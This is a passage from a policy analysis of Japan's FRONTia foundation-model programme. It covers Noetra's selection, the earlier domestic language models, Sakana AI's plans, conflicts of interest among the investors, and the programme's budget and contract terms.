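3. Remove the less useful parts of the resulting 31-billion-parameter model until 8 billion parameters remain, a process called pruning.
4. Train the pruned model again, with the 31-billion-parameter model as its teacher.

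Preferred Networks' *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the 8-billion-parameter model as comparable to the earlier 100-billion-parameter model. The scores from NEDO support this. The smaller model led by 0.63 to 0.57 on JMMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, and by 7.0 to 6.4 on the Japanese version of MT-Bench, which grades conversation out of 10. On the Jaster benchmark, the two tied at 0.57 with no worked examples, and the smaller model was slightly ahead with four.

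In about a year, the company matched its own flagship with a model that has a twelfth of the parameters. The smaller model needs far less memory and electricity to run, which matters for machines in a factory. A large model can therefore lose much of its value very soon after somebody has paid for it.

Even a model trained "from scratch", with weights that start from random values, can pick up the mistakes and habits of a foreign language model if that model wrote some of its training text. A developer who wants full independence has to know which model wrote the text and under what licence.

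For the third generation, Preferred Networks worked with NICT, a government research institute that has collected Japanese web pages for many years. NICT reports that the partners trained models of 2, 8 and 31 billion parameters. Anyone can download the largest, *PLaMo 3 NICT 2604 31B Base*, after accepting a licence, but companies must contact Preferred Networks before using it commercially. In the same project, NICT trained a separate Japanese model of 208 billion parameters from scratch. For this model, NICT drew on 22.9 terabytes of text from about 38 billion web pages, and it has since gathered roughly twice as much.

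The current commercial version is PLaMo 3.0 Prime. Imamura describes it in *PLaMo 3.0 Prime β版をリリースしました* as the first Japanese model built from scratch that can reason, meaning it works through a problem in writing before answering. It can handle about 64,000 tokens at once. The company released a test version in March 2026 and the official version on 22 June. Morishige's hands-on test, *I tried PLaMo 3.0 Prime* (2026), has the same June date. Asia Times reported that the model costs less than half as much as comparable models from OpenAI and other foreign companies.

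### The other main lines

Three of Noetra's four core members are large technology companies, and two of those, SoftBank and NEC, already had their own language models. Universities and public institutes built several others.

| Line | Developer | Starting point | Size in parameters | A later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLaMo | Preferred Networks | From scratch | 100 billion (2024) | PLaMo 3.0 Prime (2026) |
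| Sarashina | SB Intuitions | From scratch | About 460 billion (fiscal 2024) | Sarashina mini, 70 billion (2025) |
| LLM-jp | NII and volunteers | From scratch | 172 billion (2024) | LLM-jp-3.1, smaller models (2025) |
| Fugaku-LLM | Universities, RIKEN, Fujitsu and others | From scratch | 13 billion (2024) | No direct successor |
| Swallow | Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST | Llama and Gemma | 70 billion (2023) | Versions of Llama 3.3 and Gemma 2 (2025) |
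| tsuzumi | NTT | From scratch | 7 billion (2024) | tsuzumi 2, 30 billion (2025) |
| cotomi | NEC | From scratch | 13 billion (2023) | cotomi v3 |

Sarashina is the largest of these and probably the most relevant to Noetra, whose president came from SoftBank. SB Intuitions trained a dense 70-billion-parameter version on about 2 trillion tokens and later built one with about 460 billion parameters. It has published little that would let outsiders judge the larger model. For customers, SoftBank chose the 70-billion-parameter Sarashina mini, which is much cheaper to run.

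LLM-jp is the most open. It began in May 2023 as a study group of about 30 researchers and grew to more than 2,000 members, NII's director, Sadao Kurohashi (2025), told an education ministry committee. The group publishes its models, data and tools, and also its failures, which commercial developers seldom do. It released a 13-billion-parameter model in October 2023 and began training the 172-billion-parameter one in April 2024 on computers that GENIAC paid for.

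In NII's own tests, that model scored above GPT-3.5 on average and came close to GPT-4 on some tasks. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so the group was about two years behind OpenAI. The group also built a mixture-of-experts model with eight experts of 13 billion parameters, which reached a similar level. For fiscal 2025, NII planned one with 670 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The lower figure is almost exactly the size of DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024.

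Fugaku-LLM was an experiment in using hardware Japan already had. Its developers trained it on 13,824 nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer, which has ordinary processors rather than the graphics processors (GPUs) that most AI developers use. The training data came to about 380 billion tokens, roughly 60 per cent of them Japanese, and the model scored 5.5 out of 10 on Japanese MT-Bench. The project showed that Fugaku could train a large language model, but other Japanese developers have generally preferred GPUs.

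NTT and NEC kept their first models small because business customers with confidential documents may want a model that runs on one GPU in their own building. In 2025, Kurohashi told the committee that large Japanese companies might have to rethink their small-model approach. He thought GENIAC's computing support was working, but that nobody knew how far the start-ups could go. He named Preferred Networks, SB Intuitions and ELYZA, which adapts Meta's Llama models, as the most promising Japanese companies.

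### From scratch or adapted

Two projects from GENIAC's second round show why many developers start from a foreign model. Ubitus and its partner Deepreneur planned to train Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, on another 200 billion tokens of Japanese, Chinese and Korean to make a guide for foreign tourists in Japan. Stockmark planned to train a 100-billion-parameter model from scratch to read business documents with charts and diagrams, using about 2 trillion tokens, ten times as many.

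Meta had trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations for each parameter and token, the computing comes to roughly:

- Meta's original training: 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.
- Ubitus's additional training: 6 × 405 billion × 200 billion = 4.9 × 10²³ operations.
- Stockmark's training from scratch: 6 × 100 billion × 2 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

Judged by computing alone, it is hard to argue for training from scratch. Ubitus built on Meta's model and needed about one seventy-fifth of the computing Meta had already used to train it. Stockmark started from scratch and needed two and a half times as much computing as Ubitus, for a model a quarter of the size trained on far less text.

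Ubitus, however, is limited by Meta's decisions. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so every token of an answer takes about 810 billion operations, even for a simple question such as when a temple closes. The weights fill about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Meta also chose how the model splits text into tokens, and a method that suits English can break Japanese into more tokens, which makes each answer slower. More training on Japanese can weaken the model's existing skills, and Ubitus cannot mix in Meta's original training data to prevent this because Meta has not released it.

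The adaptation also has to be repeated for each new base model. Ubitus can reuse its 200 billion tokens, but its changes to the weights fit only this version of Llama. The Swallow team first adapted Llama 2 with about 100 billion tokens, then repeated the work for later Llama models and for Google's Gemma. This is still much cheaper than training each model from scratch, so it is a sensible choice for a university, but the team can only improve on the models that Meta or Google decides to publish.

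A model trained from scratch can sometimes compete despite the difference in computing power. On JHumanEval, a test of writing code from Japanese instructions, NEDO reports a score of 0.70 for the 8-billion-parameter PLaMo 2 and 0.6 for the 70-billion-parameter Swallow model, which is based on Llama 3. The comparison is not quite even, because PLaMo had the help of a debugger and was about a year newer. But it suggests that good data and a newer method can make up for a much smaller size on a narrow task.

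### The trial in Government AI

The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes a test that may provide the most useful comparison with foreign models. The agency planned to try models from five Japanese companies in GENAI, the AI system for civil servants. It is running three of them, NTT's tsuzumi 2, Fujitsu's Takane 32B and Preferred Networks' PLaMo 2.0 Prime, on Sakura Cloud, the only Japanese-built service among the government's approved cloud providers.

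In each blind test, a civil servant asks a question and picks the better answer without knowing which model wrote it. The agency compares the models being tested with those GENAI already uses. It scheduled several rounds from September to November 2026 and will use the results, along with reliability and cost, to decide how to buy AI from the next fiscal year.

This is better evidence than a company's own benchmark scores, since the questions come from real work and the users have no product to sell. But people often prefer an answer because it is well written, and may not notice that it is wrong. The agency is also testing an old version of PLaMo. Preferred Networks had already released 2.1 Prime in October 2025, and 3.0 Prime came out before the blind tests began. A model that drafts good letters in Japanese may also be useless for robots.

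Officials use the word "domestic" loosely. The agency describes all the chosen models as developed in Japan, but Fujitsu created Takane with the Canadian company Cohere, from Cohere's own model. Although Fujitsu can run Takane on Japanese servers and adapt it for Japanese customers, it did not do the original pre-training, the skill the government says it wants to keep in the country.

The trial is also a form of industrial policy. The agency's stated aims include creating steady demand for domestic AI through government purchases and giving developers feedback to improve their models. If the Japanese models do badly, the agency will have to choose between its civil servants' preferences and its wish to support the industry. Some local governments have already chosen a domestic model. Preferred Networks announced in May 2025 that a service that includes PLaMo Prime was becoming available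 to about 150 of them.

### Sakana AI

Sakana AI, which also has a stake in Noetra, avoided building foundation models for its first three years, which is the work Noetra is now starting. *Sakana AI CEO 称基础模型为贬值最快资产* (杨, 2026) reports that Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, regards foundation models as one of the fastest-depreciating assets in history. A company may spend heavily on a model, only for a competitor to offer a better one for less within a year. Sakana therefore built its products on other companies' models.

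Sakana's Fugu, which the company offered in June as an alternative to Anthropic's blocked models, coordinates several models. Sakana says Fugu did better than Anthropic's Fable 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 in certain kinds of planning, coding and testing. But Asia Times reported that it is much slower and, by one estimate, up to five times as expensive as Claude Opus 4.8.

Even the "conductor", the part of Fugu that assigns the work, can be built on a foreign model. Sakana AI has trained a version on Google's open-weight Gemma 4 and found that it coordinates as well as before. The company wants to be able to swap both the conductor and the models it directs to meet different customers' rules about where their AI comes from. A ministry could then exclude Chinese models, for instance, or use only models that run in Japan, though it would probably lose some performance.

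Namazu, the second product, is a language model service for Japanese users. Sakana takes open-weight models from Meta and DeepSeek and trains them further for Japanese language, culture and business (Faisal, 2026, *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model*). In the TechCrunch interview that Faisal reports on, Ha said that open-weight models "are usually biased towards their creators" and may refuse questions about Japanese politics.

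The third part, Sawara, is a change of direction. Sakana AI (2026) announced at a symposium in Tokyo on 26 October that it would pre-train this series of language models itself. It plans to release the first and smallest, Sawara Small, in spring 2027 and a larger one later that year. Ha told TechCrunch that training would begin in November. Sakana has not disclosed the number of parameters, the architecture or any test results.

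Ha attributes the change to training from scratch becoming affordable. This follows from the same view of depreciation. If better methods keep making models cheaper to train, a company that waits can enter for less money. This argument counts against FRONTia, because it suggests that Japan could get the same model for less by starting later. But waiting also means going longer without the skills to train one, and Ha now treats pre-training as the last capability his company lacks.

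Sawara and Noetra's models are meant for some of the same uses. Ha is aiming for security work in the short term, and industry, manufacturing and physical AI in the long term. Sakana signed a research contract with the defence ministry in July. Government customers often want to inspect the training data and run the model inside their own buildings, and Sakana is designing Sawara Small for that. Ha does not expect a domestic model to end Japan's reliance on foreign AI, and says the country will also keep using American systems.

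### From many small grants to one large project

FRONTia inherits much from these earlier projects. NEDO already knows how to select and supervise AI developers, and engineers from earlier projects have moved to Noetra. METI has also linked GENIAC's newer grants to FRONTia. Companies funded to build robot foundation models are expected to share their results with FRONTia, and those funded to build industrial datasets must include its developers among the recipients. In May 2026, METI announced the first two robot model projects, each lasting up to three years, in *Selection of Nine R&D Themes related to Making Manufacturing and Other Data* (2026).

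Earlier Japanese projects do not give Noetra a proven method for building its model. Japanese developers have trained text models of 100 billion parameters and more, and are good at making small models efficient. They have much less experience with very large mixture-of-experts models or with models that handle physical space. Woven by Toyota, for example, planned a GENIAC model that would understand video and sensor data from a city, but it would have only about 7 billion parameters.

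GENIAC's first round had 9.45 billion yen for ten developers over six months, equivalent to an average of about 1.9 billion yen a year each. Noetra and AIST can expect around 200 billion yen a year for FRONTia, roughly a hundred times as much. The total annual budget is about ten times as large, and it goes to one project instead of ten.

A single project has technical advantages over ten separate ones. Ten teams repeat much of the same work cleaning data and fixing faulty training runs, and none of them gets enough processors to train a very large model. A five-year project also gives engineers time to learn from one model before they train the next, which was difficult with six-month grants.

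But the small grants let METI see which ideas worked. Preferred Networks could try pruning while Ubitus adapted Llama and NII published everything, and one team's failure cost a few per cent of the budget. If Noetra chooses a poor architecture in its first year, no one else in the programme will be building a rival model that could reveal the mistake. That makes the independent developers more valuable to the government than their size suggests. Noetra's partners hope to release a first model by the end of March 2027, and Sakana plans to release Sawara Small at about the same time, so METI may soon be able to compare the two.

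## Who develops the model and how they were chosen

NEDO awarded all of FRONTia to one team, Noetra and AIST, ten weeks after the bid deadline. It had published detailed selection rules but kept the judging private, so outsiders can assess the rules much better than the decision.

### The call for proposals

Any company or university with a research base in Japan could apply, alone or with others, and foreign organisations could join a Japanese bid that needed their skills or facilities. NEDO asked bidders for relevant experience, staff and organisation, or a clear prospect of having them. It also accepted companies too young to have three years of accounts. Noetra probably needed both exceptions because it was new. Jiji Press' *SoftBank, Others Set Up New Firm to Develop High-Performance AI* reported on 12 April 2026, ten days before the deadline, that SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda had led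 the effort to set up the company.

NEDO did not accept bids for only part of the work, which narrowed the field. A start-up with a good vision model could not bid for the multimodal work alone, and a university group could not bid for just the research half. Each would have had to find partners for everything else in the four weeks the call was open. NEDO had a sensible reason for the rule. It wants the research to feed into the models, which a single team can arrange more easily than two separate winners.

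The budget also suggested that there would be a single winner, because it could cover only one bid of the maximum size. NEDO limited each bid to 383.4 billion yen for fiscal 2026, and *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* puts METI's funding for the project at 387.3 billion yen.

NEDO's reviewers judged proposals on seven criteria:

1. The work fits the programme's aims, respects other people's rights in data and models, and guards against leaks of technology.
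2. The bidder sets numerical performance targets, justifies them and explains how to reach them.
3. The schedule is realistic, with plans for processors, data and the main risks.
4. The staff have built foundation models from scratch, combined several kinds of data and run large groups of GPUs, and they have a clear chain of command.
5. Good developers from other employers can take part, even midway through, and the team has links with research abroad.
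6. Many companies will be able to build specialised models on the result and get them to users.
7. The bidder knows what it will publish quickly and what it will protect.

The guidelines contain no weights for these criteria. Bidders could earn extra points if the government had certified them as good employers of women, parents or young people, or if a smaller company would play an important part as a direct contractor.

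The fourth criterion was probably the hardest to meet. Only five Japanese developers are known to have trained models of 100 billion parameters or more from scratch. Two of them, SoftBank's subsidiary and Preferred Networks, ended up on Noetra's side. Another two, NII and NICT, are public institutes, which left Stockmark as the only other company.

Six outside experts met on 3 June to review the proposals. NEDO lists Hitoshi Matsubara, dean of engineering at Kyoto Tachibana University, as chair. The other academics were Masashi Sugiyama, of the University of Tokyo and the research institute RIKEN, and Tadahiro Taniguchi, of Kyoto University. The remaining members were Akiko Murakami, who heads Japan's AI Safety Institute and is an executive at the insurer SOMPO Holdings; Takuya Kudo, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey in Japan; and Atsushi Suzuki, an engineer at Microsoft Japan.

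NEDO gave prospective reviewers an outline of each bid and asked whether they had a conflict of interest. It also let applicants name people they considered interested parties. Suzuki's place on the panel is still a little surprising, since Microsoft sells AI services in Japan and owns a large stake in OpenAI. But one member of six could not have decided alone, and an internal NEDO committee made the final decision.

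NEDO did not say in its announcement how many bids it received, and under its rules it explains rejections only to the rejected applicants. It is therefore unclear whether Noetra had any competitors.

The first press reports about funding a SoftBank-backed company appeared three months before the call opened, which suggests that the government had a developer in mind from the start. Potential rival bidders could have read those reports. The call probably served mainly to test and improve a plan that officials already favoured. Noetra may still be the right choice, since few other teams in Japan had the necessary experience, but winning the award is weak evidence that its proposal was better than the alternatives.

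### A single award or a contest

South Korea organised its sovereign model programme as a contest. Its science ministry chose five teams in August 2025 and eliminated two at the first review, in January 2026. It then invited bids for one additional place. Asia Business Daily's *Motif And Trillion Labs Apply For Additional Call For 'National AI' Project* reported in February that two consortia had applied, one led by Motif Technologies and one by Trillion Labs, and that the ministry would choose between them that month.

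The main advantage of the Korean method is that the ministry can drop a team and continue with the others. NEDO reviews Noetra every year and can reduce its funding or stop the project, but it has no other developer to take over. If Noetra's first model were mediocre, officials would have to fund another year or abandon the government's main AI project, and they would probably keep funding it. Noetra's managers know this too, so the annual review is less of a threat than it appears.

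Contests also have drawbacks. A team that could be eliminated within months will work on whatever improves its score at the next review. It has little reason to spend two years recording how parts feel to the touch, although FRONTia's final model may depend on that kind of work. A contest also divides the equipment. If four teams equally shared the roughly 27,500 processors that Noetra plans to use, each would have fewer than 7,000.

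Experienced engineers may be even harder to divide among competing teams. Only two consortia applied for South Korea's extra place, so a contest can run short of serious entrants. Japan might have managed two strong teams, one built around SoftBank and NEC and the other around Preferred Networks and the public institutes, but four seems unlikely.

NEDO could have chosen one main developer and still funded a smaller rival. A tenth of the programme's average budget would be about 20 billion yen a year, roughly ten times what the average developer received in GENIAC's first round. That would not pay for a model of the same size, but it could pay for one with a different design, tested on the same robot tasks. There is a fairly good case for giving one developer most of the money, but a much weaker one for funding no competitor.

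### Noetra's owners

Noetra's 44 investors include the four core members, although Stan counted them separately. The launch statement that Honda published names 42 of the investors:

| Industry | Number | Investors |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery, robots and vehicles | 9 | Daikin, DMG Mori, Fanuc, Honda, Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Okuma, Omron, Yamazaki Mazak, Yaskawa |
| Electronics, instruments and chipmaking equipment | 9 | Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, Murata, Oki, Sharp, Shimadzu, Sony, Tokyo Electron, Toshiba |
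| Steel, chemicals, medicines and printing | 6 | Asahi Kasei, Daiichi Sankyo, JFE Steel, Kobe Steel, Nippon Steel, Toppan |
| Banks and insurers | 6 | Mitsui Sumitomo Insurance, Mizuho, MUFG, Nippon Life, Sumitomo Life, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation |
| IT, telecoms and internet | 5 | Fujitsu, KDDI Research, NEC, Rakuten, SoftBank |
| Construction, energy and logistics | 4 | Daiwa House, JERA, Kajima, SG Holdings |
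| AI developers | 3 | Matsuo Institute, Preferred Networks, Sakana AI |

Manufacturers make up 24 of the 42, including most of Japan's best-known makers of industrial robots and machine tools. These companies could supply field data and use the finished model. The list does not include Toyota, Japan's biggest car maker, or NTT, which has its own tsuzumi language models. It is headed "Major participating companies", so neither is likely to be one of the two unnamed investors.

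The size of the stakes is less clear. Jiji Press reported in April that each core member had taken more than 10 per cent and that several other firms were negotiating to become minority shareholders. The four therefore held more than 40 per cent at that point, though later investors may have diluted their shares. The Decoder described the company as a new SoftBank unit, which would imply that SoftBank holds much more than the others. Jiji's figure does not rule that out. *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026), by the market-research company IDC, refers to the "modest equity stakes" of all 44. Without exact shareholdings, it is impossible to tell whether SoftBank alone or the core members together could outvote the other shareholders.

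The core members had different roles from the beginning. SoftBank and NEC were to develop the AI, and Honda was to be the first to use it, in self-driving vehicles, according to SiliconANGLE's *Japanese tech giants launch joint venture targeting physical AI for robots* (2026), which cites Nikkei Asia. Sony's role involved robotics.

### Its president and engineers

Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, led the work on the Sarashina language models at SoftBank. He seems to hold both jobs, although Stan reported that he had left SoftBank for Noetra. Asia Times described him, just after the selection, as a senior executive officer of SoftBank Corp. 中财网's *日本AI机器人Noetra* (2026), a Chinese summary of an interview with him published the same day as Stan's article, says he is still a SoftBank executive. Holding both jobs would affect how independently he can deal with SoftBank, Noetra's largest technology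 partner.

Daisuke Okanohara, co-founder and chief executive of Preferred Networks, leads the model's development. His company has invested in Noetra and is lending it engineers from the team behind the PLaMo models, including the team's leader, Daisuke Tanaka. IDC regards Tamba and Okanohara as the "twin pillars" of the project and considers its technical side sound, because few people in Japan have built a foundation model from scratch. That seems fair for language models, but neither man's team has yet built a world model on the scale NEDO wants by 2031.

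(The date on Preferred Networks' *PFN to Participate in Noetra's Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model Project* (2026) is 16 June, two weeks before the government announced the selection. But the text says that the company's decision to take part "follows the selection" of Noetra and AIST. The date is probably a mistake for 16 July, the day of the joint launch, so it is poor evidence that Preferred Networks knew the result early.)

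Noetra plans to have about 100 engineers and researchers in fiscal 2026. Many of them will be on secondment from the core members, other investors and AIST, meaning they work at Noetra but remain employed by those organisations. Secondment is a quick way to assemble a team, and the engineers take what they learn back to their employers, which helps with the government's aim of spreading the skill to build models.

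Using engineers on loan from their employers is a less reliable way to keep a team together for five years, because an employer can call its best people back when its own projects need them. Engineers who expect to return may also hesitate to make decisions that would hurt their company. In its fifth criterion, NEDO asks bidders to keep reviewing who does what and to bring in people midway, which encourages frequent changes of staff. The final model would benefit more from a stable group that remembers why earlier training runs failed.

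Noetra's first-year timetable is tight because the company has to build its team while developing its first model, which is planned for the same fiscal year. At a workshop on 17 July, Noetra's Yoshihisa Ijiri said that the company would first hire and train many people, then assign them to four departments, for language models, multimodal models, world models and strategic research (GENIAC, 2026).

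### How the two tracks fit together

Masahiro Hamasaki, the deputy director of AIST's AI research centre, is in charge of the secretariat for the Exploratory Track, which has five research areas:

| Research area | Director | Main affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Principle discovery and efficiency | Daisuke Okanohara | Preferred Networks, Noetra |
| Vision and 3D | Yoshihisa Ijiri | Noetra |
| Speech and audio | Shinji Watanabe | Carnegie Mellon University |
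| Robotics and digital twins | Yukiyasu Domae | AIST |
| Agents | Graham Neubig | Carnegie Mellon University |

Only one of the five directors works mainly at AIST. Two are associate professors at Carnegie Mellon, an American university, and the other two help run the Development Track. Okanohara directs the whole joint project as well as one research area, and Ijiri belongs to Noetra's development strategy office.

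Research institutes often produce papers that product teams never use. Putting the same people in both tracks can help prevent this. If Noetra's model cannot detect when a stack of parts is about to slide, for example, Ijiri can direct his researchers towards that problem and then help add their solution to the next version.

However, the arrangement makes independent criticism harder. If Okanohara's researchers found a more efficient design than the one Noetra had spent a year training, he would have to decide whether his own earlier choice was wrong. NEDO could ask the other three directors to review such decisions, but they have their own research programmes to run, and two of them work in the United States.

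Okanohara also has a heavy workload, since he runs Preferred Networks, leads Noetra's model development and directs a research area. Under NEDO's guidelines, researchers must declare all their posts and other funding, and NEDO can reject a project or reduce its funding if the amount is excessive for the working time they can give the project. The guidelines also stress that institutions should have their own rules on conflicts of interest and on conflicts of commitment, which arise when a person owes time to more than one employer.

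The foreign directors reflect NEDO's wish for research partners abroad. *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026) reports that the project will work with 13 research institutions, including Oxford, Cambridge and the Institute of Science Tokyo. But Japanese export controls may apply even to teaching or joint research, and NEDO reminds contractors that they need a permit before giving certain technology to people abroad. Directors in Pittsburgh may find it harder to take a full part as the research gets closer to sensitive uses.

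### SoftBank's other interests

Two SoftBank companies are involved, and reports often confuse them. SoftBank Corp., the telecoms company, is the core member of Noetra. Its parent, the investment company SoftBank Group, controls 40.06 per cent of the votes in SoftBank Corp., according to SoftBank's *Matters Concerning Controlling Shareholder, etc* (2026).

SoftBank Group is one of the largest investors in OpenAI. In 2025 the two SoftBank companies formed a joint venture with OpenAI, called SB OAI Japan, to sell OpenAI's technology to Japanese businesses. SoftBank Group's *Management Policy and Priority Issues to Address* (2026) gives the parent company's goal as maximising the value of what it owns. A Japanese manufacturer that chose Noetra's model over an OpenAI service might therefore cost SoftBank money.

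The overlap is only partial. According to Asia Times, Noetra does not aim to compete with OpenAI or other developers of advanced general-purpose models, and a factory that wants to run a model on its own computers is not an obvious customer for OpenAI's online services. The conflict is sharper for Noetra's first model, which is meant to be the core of AI agents for businesses, a market OpenAI also wants. SoftBank could favor the OpenAI products without sabotaging Noetra's model, by assigning its better salespeople and engineers to them.

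Robotics could become a second source of conflict. SoftBank Group agreed in October 2025 to buy the robotics business of the Swiss company ABB, which competes with Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries. All three are Noetra investors, and Noetra needs their field data. They may want firm assurances before sharing it with a company whose president also works for SoftBank.

SoftBank is also a supplier. Its chief executive, Junichi Miyakawa, said at the launch that it would support Noetra with AI infrastructure, and The Decoder reported that some of the data processing would be done at the data centre SoftBank is building in Sakai, near Osaka. SoftBank could earn money from the project even if the model failed. If Tamba does hold both jobs, he has a duty to get Noetra a low price while also owing a duty to SoftBank, which would benefit from a high one. NEDO is funding the work, so it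 has good reason to check these purchases against offers from other suppliers.

### Investors that are also rivals

Sakana AI owns part of Noetra, but its Sawara models are meant for some of the same uses as Noetra's. According to Asia Times, Sakana's investors include NEC, Fujitsu and NVIDIA. NEC therefore has stakes in both developers, and NVIDIA also plans to sell processors to Noetra.

A small shareholding does not normally give a company access to technical secrets, and Noetra intends to release its weights in Japan anyway. The more serious risk for Noetra is losing engineers, because Japan has few who can pre-train a large model and Sakana will need them at the same time. Sakana's rivalry is mostly good for the government, because it gives officials some of the comparison they lose by making a single award.

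Preferred Networks has a more difficult conflict of interest because it has much more influence. It sells PLaMo to businesses and hopes to sell it to the government, while its chief executive, Okanohara, decides how to build a model that many of the same customers may get from Noetra. The company is also researching physical AI with Toyota and developing AI for defence and infrastructure with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, neither of which is among Noetra's named investors. Okanohara will regularly know things from one job that would be useful in another.

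This conflict is hard to avoid. If NEDO had barred every company with a language model to sell, it would have lost Preferred Networks, SoftBank and NEC, which have most of the relevant private experience in Japan. A more practical safeguard would be to publish who decides on the model's design and when those people must step aside. None of NEDO's seven criteria covers the other interests of a bidder's shareholders, although the fourth requires clear lines of authority.

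### Forty-four sets of demands

IDC worries most that the investors will make conflicting demands on the model. Each may want something in return for its field data, such as better performance on its own products. IDC warns that the result could be "optimal for no one" if Noetra tries to satisfy them all.

The core members' statements at the launch partly support this worry. Sony's chief executive, Hiroki Totoki, wants to use what the company learns in entertainment and semiconductors. Toshihiro Mibe of Honda mentioned mobility and robotics, while Takayuki Morita of NEC stressed economic security and specialised models for services. A model that helps make films and one that helps drive a car share some abilities, but they need different data and tests.

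IDC reports that three of the robot makers, Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries, committed in the week of Noetra's launch to building on NVIDIA's open models for robots. This is sensible, since Noetra has nothing to offer them yet, but it lets them put off sharing their best data until they see whether the Japanese model is worth it. IDC thinks the project's value depends largely on whether the 44 companies hand over their core data.

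The number of owners may matter less than it seems, because many of them compete directly. DMG Mori, Okuma and Yamazaki Mazak all make machine tools, and none would want Noetra to tune the model to another's machines. They may find it easiest to agree on a general model and tune it themselves, which is how NEDO intends companies to use it. The smaller investors probably have little power to insist on anything else, but Noetra would find it much harder to resist pressure from a core member.

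The closest thing to an official answer came at the July workshop, before IDC published its warning in August. Takuya Watanabe, head of METI's AI industry strategy office, promised transparency and said the ministry would give priority to returning results to the public. Tamba has said that Noetra's purpose is to bring together Japan's scattered AI research, according to 台灣產經新聞網. Neither statement explains who would settle a dispute between, say, Honda and Sony over what the next model should learn. IDC suggests watching what Noetra leaves out of its first model, because a company that cannot refuse its owners anything will probably try to include too much.

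## The money, the contract and who owns the result

The Japanese government has budgeted 387.3 billion yen for FRONTia in fiscal 2026. The 1 trillion yen in the headlines is the expected total for all five years, and the cabinet and parliament have to approve the rest one year at a time. In return for paying, NEDO will own most of the patents, software and equipment that Noetra creates or buys with the money.

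### What is budgeted and what is expected

Official documents give three figures for the first year:

| Fiscal 2026 figure | Document | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 387.3 billion yen | METI, draft budget, December 2025 | The programme's line in the budget |
| 383.4 billion yen | NEDO, call for proposals, March 2026 | The most that one proposal could normally request |
| 378.3 billion yen | METI, evaluation paper, April 2026 | The programme's "initial budget" in a chart of its goals |

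METI's evaluation paper also gives the 387.3 billion figure, on a different slide. None of the three documents explains the differences. The largest gap is 9 billion yen, which is about 2 per cent of the budget but roughly what GENIAC had for its entire first round.

The 1 trillion yen does not appear in any of them as the programme's total. NEDO asked bidders to propose their own five-year sum and divide it provisionally among the years. The larger figure comes from press reports, such as News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*, which has "as much as 1 trillion yen" in one sentence and "about 1 trillion yen" in another. If the total is exactly 1 trillion:

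- First year's share: 387.3 ÷ 1,000 = 38.7 per cent.
- Left for the other four years: 1,000 − 387.3 = 612.7 billion yen.
- Average for each of those years: 612.7 ÷ 4 = about 153 billion yen.

Annual spending would therefore fall by about 60 per cent after the first year. That makes sense if Noetra pays for most of its processors at the start. But the later budgets would have to cover electricity, salaries, data and any newer processors. Noetra is also supposed to build its most difficult model, the one that understands physical space, in those later years.

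Spending so much early also means the government would save less by stopping later. NEDO's first contract is to run until March 2028. By then, on the same assumption, the programme would have spent about 540 billion yen, more than half of the total.

NEDO planned to sign that contract in late August 2026, but does not seem to have announced a signing by early December. The amount may turn out lower than the budget, because NEDO can revise the plan or reduce the funding before it signs. The money also has to pay for AIST's research as well as Noetra's models, so reports that Noetra will receive the whole sum are probably wrong. (NEDO says it may disclose the value of a contract to people who ask.)

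The signing date affects Noetra's first-year plan because NEDO normally pays only for costs that arise during the contract period. If the period began on 1 September, the partners would have seven months to spend up to 387.3 billion yen before the end of the fiscal year, or about 55 billion yen a month. A later start would leave less time, unless NEDO let them carry over some of the money.

### The request for fiscal 2027

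METI submitted its next budget request on 31 August, at about the time the contract was due. The Star's *Ministry seeks unprecedented US$49bil budget* (2026), a Bloomberg report, puts the total at 7.8 trillion yen, including 2 trillion for AI, semiconductors and robots, but gives no separate figure for FRONTia. A second year of FRONTia at the average of 153 billion yen would take about 8 per cent of that 2 trillion.

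The request is 48 per cent higher than the 5.27 trillion yen that METI received from this year's initial budget and last year's supplementary budget together. Ministries had no spending ceiling on their requests this time, so METI had less reason to limit what it asked for. Jiji Press' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget* also reported that Prime Minister Takaichi wants to end the government's reliance on supplementary budgets, a change that moves more spending into the main budget. The cabinet usually approves a draft budget in late December, and the Diet, Japan's parliament, votes on it in the new year.

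METI plans to hold two reviews a year, one to approve the next budget request and one to approve the release of the money. The first request came too early to review results because Noetra had barely started work. The release of the second year's money, due by the end of March 2027, is the first decision that could take results into account.

FRONTia accounts for 77 per cent of the government's AI budget for fiscal 2026. The Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について* puts that budget at 502.7 billion yen across all ministries, leaving out programmes whose AI spending the Cabinet Office could not separate from the rest. The education ministry has about 12.2 billion yen for research on new AI techniques, and AI governance gets 1.1 billion yen across the whole government. If the later years of FRONTia cost more than expected, officials would find little to cut elsewhere in the AI budget.

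### Why this is not a subsidy

The money is legally funding for commissioned research, though press reports often describe it as assistance, which readers could easily take to mean a subsidy. *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* calls it "aid", and News On Japan calls it "support".

The project is commissioned research, which means a public body orders the work and pays the allowable costs. NEDO is the customer, and Noetra and AIST are its contractors. With a subsidy, a company runs its own project, the state pays part of the bill, and the company normally owns the result. For example, METI pays up to half the cost of certain advanced chip factories, and GENIAC pays half of a large developer's computing bill.

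NEDO justifies the commission on the grounds that the market is uncertain, processors are expensive, and the government wants a shared foundation on which many Japanese companies can build specialised models.

Uncertain demand and high costs are reasons for generous public funding, but a large subsidy could also provide that. The wish for a shared foundation is a better argument for a commission. If Noetra received a subsidy and owned the model, it could decide which companies to serve and what to charge them, including competitors of its shareholders.

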